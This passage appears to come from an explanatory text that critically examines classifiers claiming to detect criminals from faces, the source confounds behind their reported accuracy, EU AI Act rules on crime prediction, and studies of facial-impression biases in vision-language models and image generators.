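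Diabetes was a favourable case because blood tests had already shown how many cases doctors miss, and the same kind of test could check the result. No equivalent test exists for crime as a whole. Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude that assumptions about crime will always skew predictions made from arrests. They recommend varying the unknown quantities in such predictions over a plausible range and reporting how much the scores change.

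## Classifiers that claim to detect criminals from faces

Two research teams have reported that a classifier can tell criminals from other people by their faces, one with nearly 90% accuracy and the other with 97%. Both took their labels from police sources, so both studies are affected by the gap between offending and what the authorities record. Both also took their photographs of "criminals" from one kind of source and their photographs of everyone else from another. This is a source confound, a difference in where or how researchers collected the data that coincides with the label. A model can use it to predict the label without learning anything about the trait.

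### Wu and Zhang's ID photographs

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, collected 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 who had no facial hair or scars. They labelled 730 of the men as criminals. Chinese police had published 330 of these men's photographs to find wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. The photographs of the 1,126 non-criminals came from the web. These men ranged from waiters and truck drivers to lawyers and professors, and about half had university degrees.

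Wu and Zhang's description of the criminal group is not entirely consistent. They call all 730 men convicted criminals, although the police often look for suspects who have not been convicted. They also count 235 men with violent offences and 536 with non-violent ones, which adds up to 771.

The researchers cropped each photograph to the face and upper neck, reduced it to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to greyscale and evened out the brightness. They trained four kinds of classifier. Three (logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine) used measurements such as the positions of the eye and mouth corners. The fourth was a convolutional neural network, a model that learns its own visual features from the pixels. To test each classifier, they divided the photographs into ten parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the other nine.

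The neural network did best, with an accuracy of 89.51% and an AUC of 0.95. Labeling every man a non-criminal would have been 60.7% accurate.

Wu and Zhang also repeated the experiment with random labels, and accuracy fell to 48%. They correctly concluded that only a real difference between the two groups of photographs could explain the much higher accuracy with the true labels, but that difference need not be criminality. Random labelling puts police photographs and web photographs into both classes, so a model that had only learned to recognise police photographs would also do no better than chance. The test shows that the classifiers had not simply memorised the pictures, but not which difference they had learned.

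A more informative check would have been to train a classifier to separate the 330 photographs of wanted suspects from the 400 that the city police supplied. All these men had the same label, so if the classifier had separated the two sets easily, that would have suggested it could detect where a photograph came from.

### Hashemi and Hall's mugshots

Hashemi and Hall (2020), in *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect*, used a larger dataset. Their 5,000 criminal images were mugshots from a database of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and their 5,000 non-criminal images came from five other face datasets. Their neural network reached 97% accuracy.

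The study took inspiration from Cesare Lombroso, a 19th-century Italian doctor who believed that criminals are born, not made, and that their faces show it. According to *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed critique of the modern classifiers, his work fell into disrepute because it lacked valid control groups.

Hashemi and Hall later retracted their paper because, according to the retraction notice, they had not sought approval from an ethics committee before using people's biometric data. That reason does not concern the paper's method, so the retraction does not settle whether the 97% result was evidence of anything.

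Also in 2020, a Harrisburg University press release said that new software could predict whether someone was a criminal from a picture of their face, "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". The university withdrew the release at the request of the faculty involved and said they were updating their paper to address concerns.

### Differences between the sources

Bowyer and colleagues searched the descriptions of both datasets for differences that had nothing to do with the people in the pictures. The table combines their findings with details from Wu and Zhang's account.

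| | Wu and Zhang: criminal / non-criminal | Hashemi and Hall: criminal / non-criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Police / websites | One mugshot database / five other datasets |
| Purpose of the photograph | Government ID / mostly company websites | Police booking / various |
| Camera | Various, unknown / various, unknown | One model, used to digitise prints / various |
| Subject in front of the camera | A person / a person | A printed photograph / a person |
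| File format | JPEG / JPEG | PNG / JPEG |
| Colour | Same conversion to grey for both | Grey from the start / converted by the researchers |
| Share of men | 100% / 100% | 96% / 75% |

Any of the differences in Hashemi and Hall's data could help a neural network distinguish the criminal images from the non-criminal ones. JPEG compression discards some detail that PNG keeps. Digital cameras leave faint patterns of noise that forensic analysts use to identify the camera, and neural networks can detect these patterns too. Even sex helps a little, since a model that labeled every man a criminal and every woman a non-criminal would be right for 4,796 + 1,273 = 6,069 of the 10,000 images, or 60.7%.

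In both studies, source and label coincide perfectly. Write *y* for the label (1 for criminal, 0 for non-criminal) and *s* for the source (1 for police, 0 for other). Since *y* = *s* for every photograph, any classifier *f* satisfies

P(*f*(*x*) = *y*) = P(*f*(*x*) = *s*)

Because the photographs' sources match their labels perfectly, a classifier's accuracy at detecting criminals is exactly its accuracy at detecting each photograph's source. Testing on held-out photographs cannot separate the two because they have the same perfect match.

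Hashemi and Hall knew that the camera, lighting, angle, distance and resolution differed between their two groups. They called these differences negligible in most cases, but conceded that they "might have slightly contributed" and warned against assuming that the accuracy would generalise. Bowyer and colleagues think it far more likely that the network relied only on these differences. We cannot tell from the data who is right, but the burden of proof is on those who claim that the network detected criminality.

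The labels are also a problem, because US police take a mugshot when they book someone after an arrest, whether or not a conviction follows. Bowyer and colleagues found none of the words "criminal", "convicted" or "guilty" in the file that documents NIST's mugshot database. They also could not match Hashemi and Hall's dataset to its stated source. Hashemi and Hall reported obtaining 8,401 mugshots, but NIST's page for the database lists 3,248.

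### Smiles and the choice of photograph

Wu and Zhang avoided several of these problems by using ID photographs in the same file format and processing them all in the same way. But the photographs still served different purposes, a weakness that Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who taught a university course on misleading uses of data, examined in Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*. People usually choose website pictures of themselves or others to make a good impression, but a police force's ID photograph is unlikely to have been chosen for that reason.

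Bergstrom and West noticed the effect of this choice in the facial measurements that best separated the two groups. By the averages in Wu and Zhang's table, the criminals' upper lips were about 20% more curved, and the angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the two corners of the mouth was about 23% smaller (the text of their paper swaps the percentages). When someone smiles, the corners of the mouth spread and the upper lip straightens, so both differences would be expected if the non-criminals were smiling and the criminals were not.

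The published pictures fit this explanation. Bergstrom and West saw faint smiles on the three sample non-criminals and frowns or scowls on the three sample criminals, and they saw the same contrast in the composite faces that Wu and Zhang made from each group. However, six photographs and a few composites cannot establish what the other 1,850 photographs looked like. Smiling also does not obviously explain the third and by far the smallest difference, which was that the inner corners of the eyes were 5.6% closer together among the criminals.

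The explanation is still much more plausible than the one it replaces, because it requires only that people look friendlier in photos meant for customers than in ID photos.

### A classifier trained on mugshots and news photographs

Bowyer and colleagues built a simple classifier to see how much accuracy a difference between image sources could produce. They labelled 1,721 frontal faces from a NIST mugshot database as criminal and 1,721 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of web photographs used to test face recognition, as non-criminal. They used a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between two classes, rather than a neural network, and described each picture only by the directions of the edges in each small patch. After training on 60% of the images, the classifier labelled 95.86% of the rest correctly.

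This result alone proves little about criminality. The people in the two collections presumably also differ in how many have been arrested, so someone could still insist the classifier had detected criminals.

In a second, more telling step, Bowyer and colleagues applied the same classifier to 689 faces from FERET, another research dataset, in which they expected few or no convicted criminals. The classifier labeled 63% of the faces criminal. One possible reason is that posed frontal portraits look more like mugshots than photos taken in everyday settings do, although the researchers did not test this.

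A model that detected criminality would not flag most of a group of presumably ordinary people. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be very accurate on held-out photographs and still be useless at detecting criminals. It also shows how testing on photographs from a third source can expose the failure. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the papers claiming success did not run such a test.

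The experiment does not show that faces contain no information about criminality. A model could learn a weak real signal along with a strong source confound, and still fail on FERET because the confound outweighs that signal. The experiment also does not prove that Hashemi and Hall's neural network used the same cues, since the method and most of the data were different.

Research on other tasks makes the source explanation more likely. Bowyer and colleagues cite Torralba and Efros, who found about a decade earlier that standard classifiers were surprisingly good at identifying which dataset an image came from. Bowyer and colleagues also describe a dataset for recognising relatives from their faces, in which both pictures in each related pair were taken from the same photograph. Lopez and colleagues showed that comparing the colours of the two pictures, without analysing the faces, identified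 relatives better than several published algorithms.

### Which photograph shows a criminal?

Bowyer and colleagues also argue that better data could not rescue these classifiers because the task itself makes no sense. They imagine five photographs of the same person:

- A: before the person has ever thought of committing a crime
- B: after the person has decided to commit one
- C: after the crime, but before the arrest
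- D: in prison, after the conviction
- E: after release

A developer has to label each photograph, and Bowyer and colleagues argue that every choice implies an implausible belief about faces.

| Photographs labelled "criminal" | Belief it requires |
|---|---|
| All five | Some people are born criminals, and their faces show it |
| B to E | Intending to commit a crime changes the face |
| C to E | Committing a crime changes the face |
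| D and E | A conviction changes the face |
| D only | A conviction changes the face, and release changes it back |

In a second thought experiment, a state relaxes its marijuana law, as many US states have done although the drug remains illegal under federal law. Photographs of a marijuana user taken the day before and the day after the change might need different labels, even though the face is the same. Marital rape, a much more serious offence, raises the same problem, since US states made it a crime at different times between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s.

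These are strong arguments against the claim that "criminal" names a property that a camera can record. Age is a property of that kind, because it comes with wrinkles and is the same in every jurisdiction. But the arguments do not refute the weaker claim that faces correlate with convictions. To test that claim, a developer could define the label as "a court in this country convicted this person before 2026" and apply it to every photograph of the person. All five photographs would be labelled criminal, and the developer would not have to believe in born criminals. The definition would also specify which country's law counts and at what time.

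Such a correlation could arise even if facial structure had no link to character. Poverty, for instance, can affect people's skin, teeth and weight, and may also make a conviction more likely. Biased verdicts could also produce a correlation. Bergstrom and West cite research, mostly from the United States, in which juries were more likely to convict unattractive defendants. They find it more plausible that faces influence verdicts than that faces reveal criminal tendencies, and they suggest that Wu and Zhang's classifier might have learned which faces are "convictable". Chinese courts work differently, but their judges may have similar biases.

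A little evidence supports the weaker claim. Bowyer and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Royer in which people guessed who was a criminal from photographs that all came from the same source. Their accuracy was low but above chance. Royer concluded that information other than the face was probably an important influence, and warned against using the results in criminal justice. An earlier study by Valla and colleagues also found that people could sometimes tell the difference, but it combined mugshots of arrested people with campus photographs of students, so it had the same source confound as the classifiers.

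Bowyer and colleagues call attempts to detect criminality from faces "necessarily doomed to fail". That conclusion is justified if the aim is to measure a trait, but too strong if the aim is only to predict convictions somewhat better than chance. Whether faces can predict convictions that well is an empirical question that neither Wu and Zhang's nor Hashemi and Hall's data can answer. Even if faces can predict convictions, the score would not measure criminality, since courts might convict offenders with some kinds of face more often.

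### Wu and Zhang's reply

Wu and Zhang answered their critics in May 2017 in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They agreed that the word "criminality" belonged in quotation marks and that they should have warned readers about possible biases in the data. They called it "a serious oversight" to have used court convictions as the "ground truth".

They also apologised for not telling readers that they could not control for the men's social and economic status, because they had no access to that information. They expected that their classifiers would have done worse with such controls. Part of the reported accuracy may therefore come from differences in wealth or occupation between the two groups.

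Wu and Zhang partly disagreed about facial expressions, saying they had controlled for obvious ones such as smiles but not for subtle ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composite non-criminal faces, even when prompted to look for them, and found these faces only somewhat more relaxed than the criminal ones. Wu and Zhang suggested that cultural differences might explain this. But a relaxed expression is just as much a confound as a smile, since neither is part of a person's facial structure. Wu and Zhang also confirmed that organisations such as estate agents and law firms had taken most of the non-criminal photographs for their websites, while the government had issued the criminals' ID photographs.

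Their best defence, in a revised version of the paper, was to add random noise to the photographs to hide any pattern left by a particular camera. The neural network's accuracy fell from 89.51% to 76.88% at the highest noise level, still well above the 60.7% available by always answering "non-criminal". Classifiers that used only the positions of facial landmarks lost between 2 and 6 percentage points. Camera noise is therefore unlikely to explain all of the accuracy. The results do not rule out the influence of facial expression, because the landmarks include the corners of the mouth, or of differences in the distance between the camera and the face, which can change a face's apparent proportions.

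Wu and Zhang also objected to press reports that a positive result meant a nine in ten chance of criminality. They put the crime rate in China at 0.36%, and assumed that the classifier flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a flagged man is a criminal:

P(criminal, given flagged) = (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 4.39%

Among 100,000 men, the classifier would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals, but also about 6,975 of the 99,640 others, so only 4.39% of the men it flagged would be criminals. Wu and Zhang opposed any practical use of their method, partly for this reason. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the error rates they measured would hold for the general population. If the classifier mainly recognises the source of a photograph or the expression on a face, those rates would not hold, and the true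 share could be far lower.

Wu and Zhang defended the broader project by arguing that experts could produce objective labels and that statistical methods can correct labeling errors. But these corrections, like those for arrest records, depend on outside information, which Wu and Zhang did not have.

Finally, they said that their only motive was to find out whether machines could learn human-like impressions of faces, and that criminality had seemed an easy test case. That is a different construct from the one in their paper. A model of people's impressions needs labels that record impressions, but they had trained their classifiers on labels from the police. They did not adopt the narrower aim when they revised the paper. The new abstract said that the classifiers "empirically establish the validity" of inferring criminality from faces, whereas the original had said only that they "produce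 evidence" for it.

### Designs that would be more convincing

Bowyer and colleagues propose that reviewers reject any paper that uses machine learning to predict labels from images if the images with different labels come from entirely different sources. This rule would have excluded both Wu and Zhang's study and Hashemi and Hall's without requiring anyone to identify the cue each model had used.

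A study could comply with the rule and still have a partial confound that greatly inflates its accuracy. For example, if 90% of the criminal photographs came from the police and 90% of the non-criminal photographs came from the web, a model that recognised only the source would be 90% accurate. Researchers would also need to test whether the model works within each source and on sources absent from the training data.

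Bowyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of dataset for anyone who still wants to test the idea. One would consist of photographs of pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. The other would use group photographs, such as those of sports teams or bands, and pair a person who has a criminal record with the most similar-looking person in the same photograph who does not.

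Group photographs control well for most of the differences in the table above, because everyone in the picture was photographed on the same occasion, with the same camera, lighting and file format. They may not control for differences in social background or expression.

Identical twins share their genes and usually much of their upbringing, so a classifier that could tell which twin was the criminal would be more impressive. But comparing twins is a poor test of Lombroso's theory that criminality and its facial signs are both inborn. The twins would share any inherited signs, so a failure to distinguish them would not count against the theory. A success would suggest that something later in their lives, possibly prison or poverty, had affected their faces. Both twins' photographs would also have to come from the same kind of source.

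A third proposal is to keep the test data secret and limit how often researchers can submit a model. Otherwise they could keep adjusting their methods until one happened to score well on the test set.

None of these designs corrects the labels. Even with a perfectly matched set of group photographs, a good result would be evidence only that faces correlate with having a criminal record.

### Photographs in bail predictions

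Recent vision-language models accept both pictures and text, so a court could in principle give one a defendant's photograph along with the case file. In *Judging by Appearances*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested four such models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on whether to grant bail. They found no dataset with both photographs and bail decisions, so they combined mugshots of Illinois prisoners with cases from Indian courts. They paired each case with photographs of Black men, white men, Black women and white women, none of whom was the defendant.

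The photographs in the study have no connection to the cases, so any effect they have on a model's answer is a mistake. The study can test for this mistake, but it cannot show whether a defendant's face helps to predict a judge's decision.

The models matched the judges' decisions in only 42% to 58% of cases. The published error rates imply that the judges had granted bail in about 63% of the test cases, so a program that always granted bail would have matched them more often than any of the four models. When the models refused bail that the judge had granted, their confidence was high about 68% of the time. Basu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the four groups, although the models refused bail to men slightly more often than to women. These comparisons cover only race and sex, so they could miss an effect of expression or attractiveness, which vary within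 each group.

The researchers then gave the models similar past cases to consult and trained them further on bail decisions. The best model reached 75.72% accuracy. The researchers hid the photographs during this training, so the improvement is not evidence that faces are informative. The target was still an institutional label, so the 75.72% measures agreement with judges, not how well the models predict crime.

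### The European ban on some crime predictions

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of their personality traits and characteristics. It prohibits selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose, or using it. Systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime are exempt if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes that EU legislators made to the Act in July 2026, shows this provision unchanged.

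Because of the word "solely", the ban does not cover crime-prediction tools that also use other kinds of evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, explains that the Act classes such systems as high-risk instead of forbidding them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the same classification to systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending for law enforcement, if they do not rely solely on profiling, personality traits or past criminal behaviour.

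Article 5(1)(d) does not mention faces. A system that predicted future offences from a photograph alone would probably fall under it, because a photograph contains no objective facts about a crime. It is less clear whether the article covers a classifier like Wu and Zhang's, which sorts people by their existing records and does not explicitly predict what they will do. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer certain traits, including race, political opinions and sexual orientation, but criminality is not one of them.

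The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for enforcing it since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published before enforcement began, found that most member states in the consultation saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices. They said there was still too little practical experience to judge how well the prohibitions work. The ban on crime prediction does not depend on accuracy, so a developer could not escape it by reporting that a system was 97% correct.

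## Facial impressions in general-purpose AI models

Wu and Zhang later said they had aimed to see whether machines could learn human-like impressions of faces, which a model can measure. People often agree about which strangers look trustworthy, so a model can learn to predict their judgments. It is a mistake to read the prediction as a fact about the person in the picture. General-purpose AI models that accept images now judge trustworthiness from faces on request, although they were not built to detect criminality.

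### Trait, impression and outcome

Three quantities need separate names. The trait is how trustworthy a person actually is. The consensus impression is how trustworthy the person's face looks to the average observer. The outcome is something that happens to the person, such as a prison sentence or a job offer, which other people's impressions may influence.

People judge from a face within moments whether a stranger is trustworthy, as Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015) describe in a review of the field. Alexander Todorov, a psychologist, also helped to develop a way of producing faces that make a chosen impression. Researchers ask people to rate many faces, then use a statistical model to find the features that go with high ratings. In simplified form, if *x* is a list of numbers describing the shape and texture of a face, then

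average rating = *a* + *w* · *x* + error

where the weights *w* give the contribution of each feature. Adding a multiple of *w* to *x* produces a version of the same face that looks more trustworthy, and subtracting it produces one that looks less so. The only data are ratings, so *w* describes an opinion that the raters share and contains nothing about how anyone behaves.

Looking like a criminal is largely the same kind of impression. *Do Characteristics of Faces That Convey Trustworthiness and Dominance Underlie Perceptions of Criminality?* (Flowe, 2012) found that people saw criminal-looking faces as less trustworthy and more dominant, in both mugshots and controlled photographs.

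The error model for arrests can show how a classifier might learn which faces are "convictable", as Bergstrom and West suggested. Suppose 60% of defendants are guilty, whatever they look like, but juries are readier to convict those who look untrustworthy:

| | Looks untrustworthy | Looks trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (*p*) | 60% | 60% |
| Convicted if guilty (*d*) | 90% | 80% |
| Convicted if innocent (*f*) | 30% | 10% |
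| Conviction rate | 66% | 52% |

A classifier trained on these verdicts would learn to score untrustworthy-looking defendants 0.66 and the others 0.52. It would predict convictions better than chance on new cases from the same courts, but its scores would not indicate who is guilty. Among convicted defendants, those with the higher score would be more likely to be innocent (18% against 8%), because juries had convicted them on weaker grounds.

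### Faces and court decisions

The best-known evidence that this happens in real courts comes from *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes* (Wilson and Rule, 2015). Among 742 convicted murderers in Florida, those with less trustworthy-looking faces were more likely to have received a death sentence rather than a life sentence.

Wilson and Rule repeated the test with people who had been convicted and later exonerated, to check whether the association arose because the worst murderers also look the least trustworthy. There were 37 exonerees, according to Scientific American's *Convicts with Untrustworthy, Aggressive Faces more Likely to Get Death Penalty*. The association appeared again, although these people were innocent and the severity of the crimes could not have shown in their faces. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Trustworthiness of an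 Inmate's Face May Seal His Fate*, the two researchers describe the bias as operating "independent of any potential kernels of truth".

In *Facial trustworthiness and criminal sentencing*, Kramer and Gardner tried to replicate the finding with the original photographs, with several photographs of each person, and with a larger group of people. All three attempts gave it little support, and Kramer and Gardner concluded that facial trustworthiness has no real influence on sentences in serious criminal cases. They also found that the choice of photograph clearly affected how people judged the same person, so a trustworthiness rating partly reflects the photograph.

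Experiments with invented cases more consistently support the idea that facial impressions affect verdicts. Wilson and Rule (2016), in *Hypothetical Sentencing Decisions are Associated with Actual Capital Punishment Outcomes*, presented people who were not criminals as murderers and found that participants used facial trustworthiness when sentencing them. In a pretest for *Can we reduce facial biases?*, 320 participants found defendants with untrustworthy faces guilty more often. *Effects of Male Defendants' Attractiveness and Trustworthiness on Simulated Judicial Decisions* reports that in simulated swindling trials, a one-unit rise in rated trustworthiness multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 0.59, while attractiveness had almost no correlation with the verdict.

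Participants in such experiments have much less information than a real jury, so their decisions probably exaggerate the influence of a face. Outside the courts, Sutherland and Young (2022) cite research in which perceived trustworthiness predicted consumers' choices and online lending. The evidence on hiring mostly concerns a different impression, attractiveness. These studies make it plausible that facial impressions affect outcomes, but they do not establish how strong the effect is in any particular institution. Anyone who offers a correlation between faces and convictions as evidence of a trait has to rule out the possibility that facial impressions influenced the convictions.

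### How accurate first impressions are

Some psychologists think that impressions of trustworthiness contain a "kernel of truth", a small amount of real information about character. In *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, Foo, Sutherland and colleagues report two meta-analyses, one of the correlation between perceived and actual trustworthiness and one of whether people judge trustworthiness better than chance. Sutherland and Young cite this work when they say that impressions of traits have "at best only limited accuracy".

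The accuracy of facial impressions can be fragile. In *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth*, men did better than chance at picking which of two photographed women had reported no infidelity. When men rated women one at a time, their ratings showed no accuracy.

Other evidence goes against the idea that facial impressions contain a kernel of truth. Rule et al. (2013) compared judgments of how trustworthy students' faces looked with whether the students had cheated, and found no relationship. They suggest that these judgments may be subjective impressions on which people happen to agree. Such agreement makes the impressions reliable but not valid.

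In the invented courts above, a study that measured trustworthiness by criminal convictions could wrongly find a kernel of truth in facial impressions, because the juries' impressions had helped produce the convictions. Cheating that researchers record themselves is a better criterion, since whether a student cheated doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their face.

Even a genuine correlation might not come from the structure of the face. Over and Cook argue that research on first impressions has systematically confused stable features with behaviour such as expression, head tilt and gaze. A friendly person may smile more in photographs, for example, but that information is lost when they stop smiling. The disputed signal is weak and its origin uncertain, and even the more favourable interpretation gives little support for judging individuals by their faces.

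### Language models and computer-generated faces

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models make the same judgments of character from faces as people do. It reported 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. Seven used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other six repeated two of these with each of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

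Apart from one experiment with monkeys, all the faces were computer-generated and came from earlier research by Todorov and others. For each trait, the researchers used ten base faces, each altered in steps to look more or less trustworthy or competent. They made three pairs from each base face, whose versions differed by 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations on the features linked to the impression. The model had to choose one face from each pair, and the researchers varied which face came first.

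The simplest questions were which person was more trustworthy or more competent. In another experiment, the model had to choose who was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking, or to run a Ponzi scheme. In a fourth, it had to advise on whom to appoint as a university president, whose start-up to fund, and who should manage a retirement portfolio. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model chose the face that human ratings would predict.

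| Model and question | All pairs | 6 SD apart | 4 SD apart | 2 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, competence | 87.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, trustworthiness | 72.7 | 97.0 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, serious crimes | 68.7 | 91.1 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o, decisions | 75.2 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5, decisions | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, decisions | 87.0 | 88.3 | 96.1 | 76.7 |
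| Claude Sonnet 4.5, decisions | 89.4 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 69.5 |

GPT-4o picked the less trustworthy-looking face as the more likely offender in 68.7% of trials, and in 91.1% when the faces differed most. GPT-5 favored the more competent-looking face in 97.0% of the decisions about jobs and money. Newer models were more influenced by the faces than GPT-4o when advising on these decisions.

The 91.1% cannot be a rate of accuracy at detecting criminals, because the people pictured do not exist and the question of which one is the serial killer has no correct answer. The same software generated both faces in each pair from the same base face, which removes the differences between sources that undermined the classifiers trained on police photographs. The faces differed in the features that people associate with trustworthiness. The answers varied although no trait was present, so on Borsboom and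 colleagues' account they do not measure a trait.

The experiments show that a model can produce confident-looking judgments of character even when the facial features it uses carry no information about character. The same features might carry some information in real people, as defenders of the kernel of truth could argue, but showing this would require studying real people with a good measure of their conduct.

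Lehr and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o had memorised published ratings of these faces. It could not identify the faces or their source when asked. It also chose more consistently when the faces differed more, whereas a model that had memorised each face should have been just as consistent on similar pairs. When asked to pick the more trustworthy of two rhesus macaques from photographs, in 66% of 150 trials it chose the one that people had rated as nicer. This suggests that the model had learned a general association, but it does not show which features mattered, and the monkeys' expressions could have played a part.

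The researchers tested a larger set of accusations and kept only those that GPT-4o would answer, so the 68.7% does not measure how often it would agree to accuse someone. One of the three remaining questions was about being arrested, which is an institutional label. A model's answer to that question could reflect a prediction that police arrest people who look untrustworthy, rather than a judgment that faces reveal character. The significance tests compare hundreds of trials with chance, but these trials are repeated judgments of only 30 pairs. The repetition hardly matters for a rate of 91%, but it makes the smaller effects less certain.

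### The limits of forced choice

A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a nearly unanimous result. The psychologist Louis Thurstone described the reason in 1927. If repeated judgments of faces A and B have averages *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> and standard deviations *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>, and vary independently around those averages, then

P(A chosen) = Φ((*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>) / √(*s*<sub>A</sub>² + *s*<sub>B</sub>²))

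where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. Suppose A scores half a point higher than B on average. If both standard deviations are 1.1, A wins 63% of the time. If they are 0.3, A wins 88% of the time, although the average difference is the same.

Lehr and colleagues used Thurstone's method to estimate from earlier human ratings how people would have done on the competence task. The estimate was 62.7%, compared with 87.8% for GPT-4o. They suggest that the model amplifies the human bias, but acknowledge that the gap may partly reflect how uniform its answers are, since they all come from one model rather than from many people who disagree with each other.

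Uniformity is probably only part of the explanation, because GPT-4o also followed the statistical model of human impressions more closely than people did. As the gap between the faces grew from 2 to 6 standard deviations, the estimated human rate rose only from 60% to 64%, while GPT-4o's rose from 70% to 98%. People often rated the most extreme faces as less competent than moderate ones, but GPT-4o rated them as the most competent.

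To check that forced choice had not created the effect, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate faces one at a time on a nine-point scale, 50 times each. The degree of alteration explained 81.0% of the variance in its ratings and 3.6% of the variance in human ratings, so the effect does not depend on comparing two faces. But the check covered only competence, GPT-4o and three of the ten base faces. Explained variance also depends on how much the raters disagree, so this comparison has the same problem as the comparison of choice rates.

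*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested what models do when they can decline to judge, which neither format measures. It showed eight models 1,505 photographs of real people and offered "Cannot tell" as an answer to questions that a face cannot settle. On questions about people's roles and status, GPT-5.2 gave a different answer 6.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-Vision 99% of the time. One question was whether the person looks more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. *FairLens* accepts only "Cannot tell", although the question is literally about appearance, so an impression would answer it.

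Lehr and colleagues also told the models to rely on instinct when unsure, so their results are best read as showing which way a model leans when it does choose. The wording and format of the task can change that direction. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited only the faces in photographs and asked five models to compare the photographs. The models tended to favour men when asked who earned more and women when asked whom they would feel safer approaching. The researchers discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

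### Generated pictures of people with a criminal record

Image generators can reveal a stereotype without being asked to judge anyone. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave AI-generated faces to two image generators, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI. They asked each model to make the person look like someone with or without a criminal record, and specified a race. A second prompt asked for a character in a thriller who turns out to be innocent or to have a criminal record. The models complied with more than 97% of these requests.

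The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the two sets of pictures apart. They also split each set in half and trained classifiers to tell the halves apart. The ranges below cover both prompts.

| Pictures compared | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent and innocent | 46–48% | 45–47% |
| Criminal and criminal | 43–52% | 49–51% |
| Innocent and criminal | 71–77% | 86–87% |

The same-condition comparisons show what accuracy to expect when the pictures don't differ systematically. If a classifier had separated two halves of the innocent set with 80% accuracy, that would have pointed to a fault, such as copies of the same picture in the training and test data. Because the same-condition results were close to 50%, the higher figures show that the request changed the pictures in a consistent way. The estimates are still imprecise, and the lowest, 71%, has a margin of error of about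 11 percentage points.

A same-condition comparison cannot show what the consistent difference is. Datta and colleagues' first prompt did not forbid props, and a classifier separated OpenAI's pictures with about 97% accuracy. The researchers discovered only by looking at the pictures that the criminal set contained mugshot backgrounds, police placards and printed text. The same-condition comparisons had still been near chance because both halves of the criminal set contained the same props. The researchers then added an instruction against mugshots, text and placards.

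Removing these props lowered the accuracy but did not show that the remaining difference was in facial structure. In a separate experiment on sexual orientation, the researchers cropped the pictures to the face and also tested a subset with neutral expressions. Accuracy remained well above chance, at 85% and 72%. They report no such checks for criminality, so expression, clothing or lighting may account for some of the 71–87% accuracy.

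No one in these pictures has a criminal record, so the classifiers were detecting the instruction given to the image model. Their accuracy measures how consistently that model depicts criminals. The depiction also differs between models. Classifiers separated pictures from Qwen, a model with downloadable weights, with only 54% and 61% accuracy under two prompts. A property of real criminals would not depend on the image model used.

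### Trustworthiness scores for historical portraits

A study of old paintings shows how easily an impression can turn into a claim about something else. In *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe*, Safra, Chevallier and colleagues (2020) asked whether people in Europe had become more trusting over the centuries. They generated artificial faces that varied in perceived trustworthiness, trained an algorithm to predict that impression from facial muscle movements, such as those in smiling, and then applied the algorithm to portraits.

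In 1,962 paintings from the National Portrait Gallery in London, dated from 1505 to 2016, the score rose by 0.14 per century. In 4,106 portraits from an online collection of Western European art, it rose by 0.07. The researchers used the score as a proxy for social trust and found that it rose with national income.

The original article left the word "perceived" out of its title and often called the quantity simply "trustworthiness". A caption on a page from ENS, the French institution where the researchers worked, described the face of Thomas Cranmer, a 16th-century archbishop, as "estimated as lowly trustworthy". In *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, Spanton and Guest (2022) objected that the study confused how trustworthy a face looks with how people behave. They compared the study to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the body.

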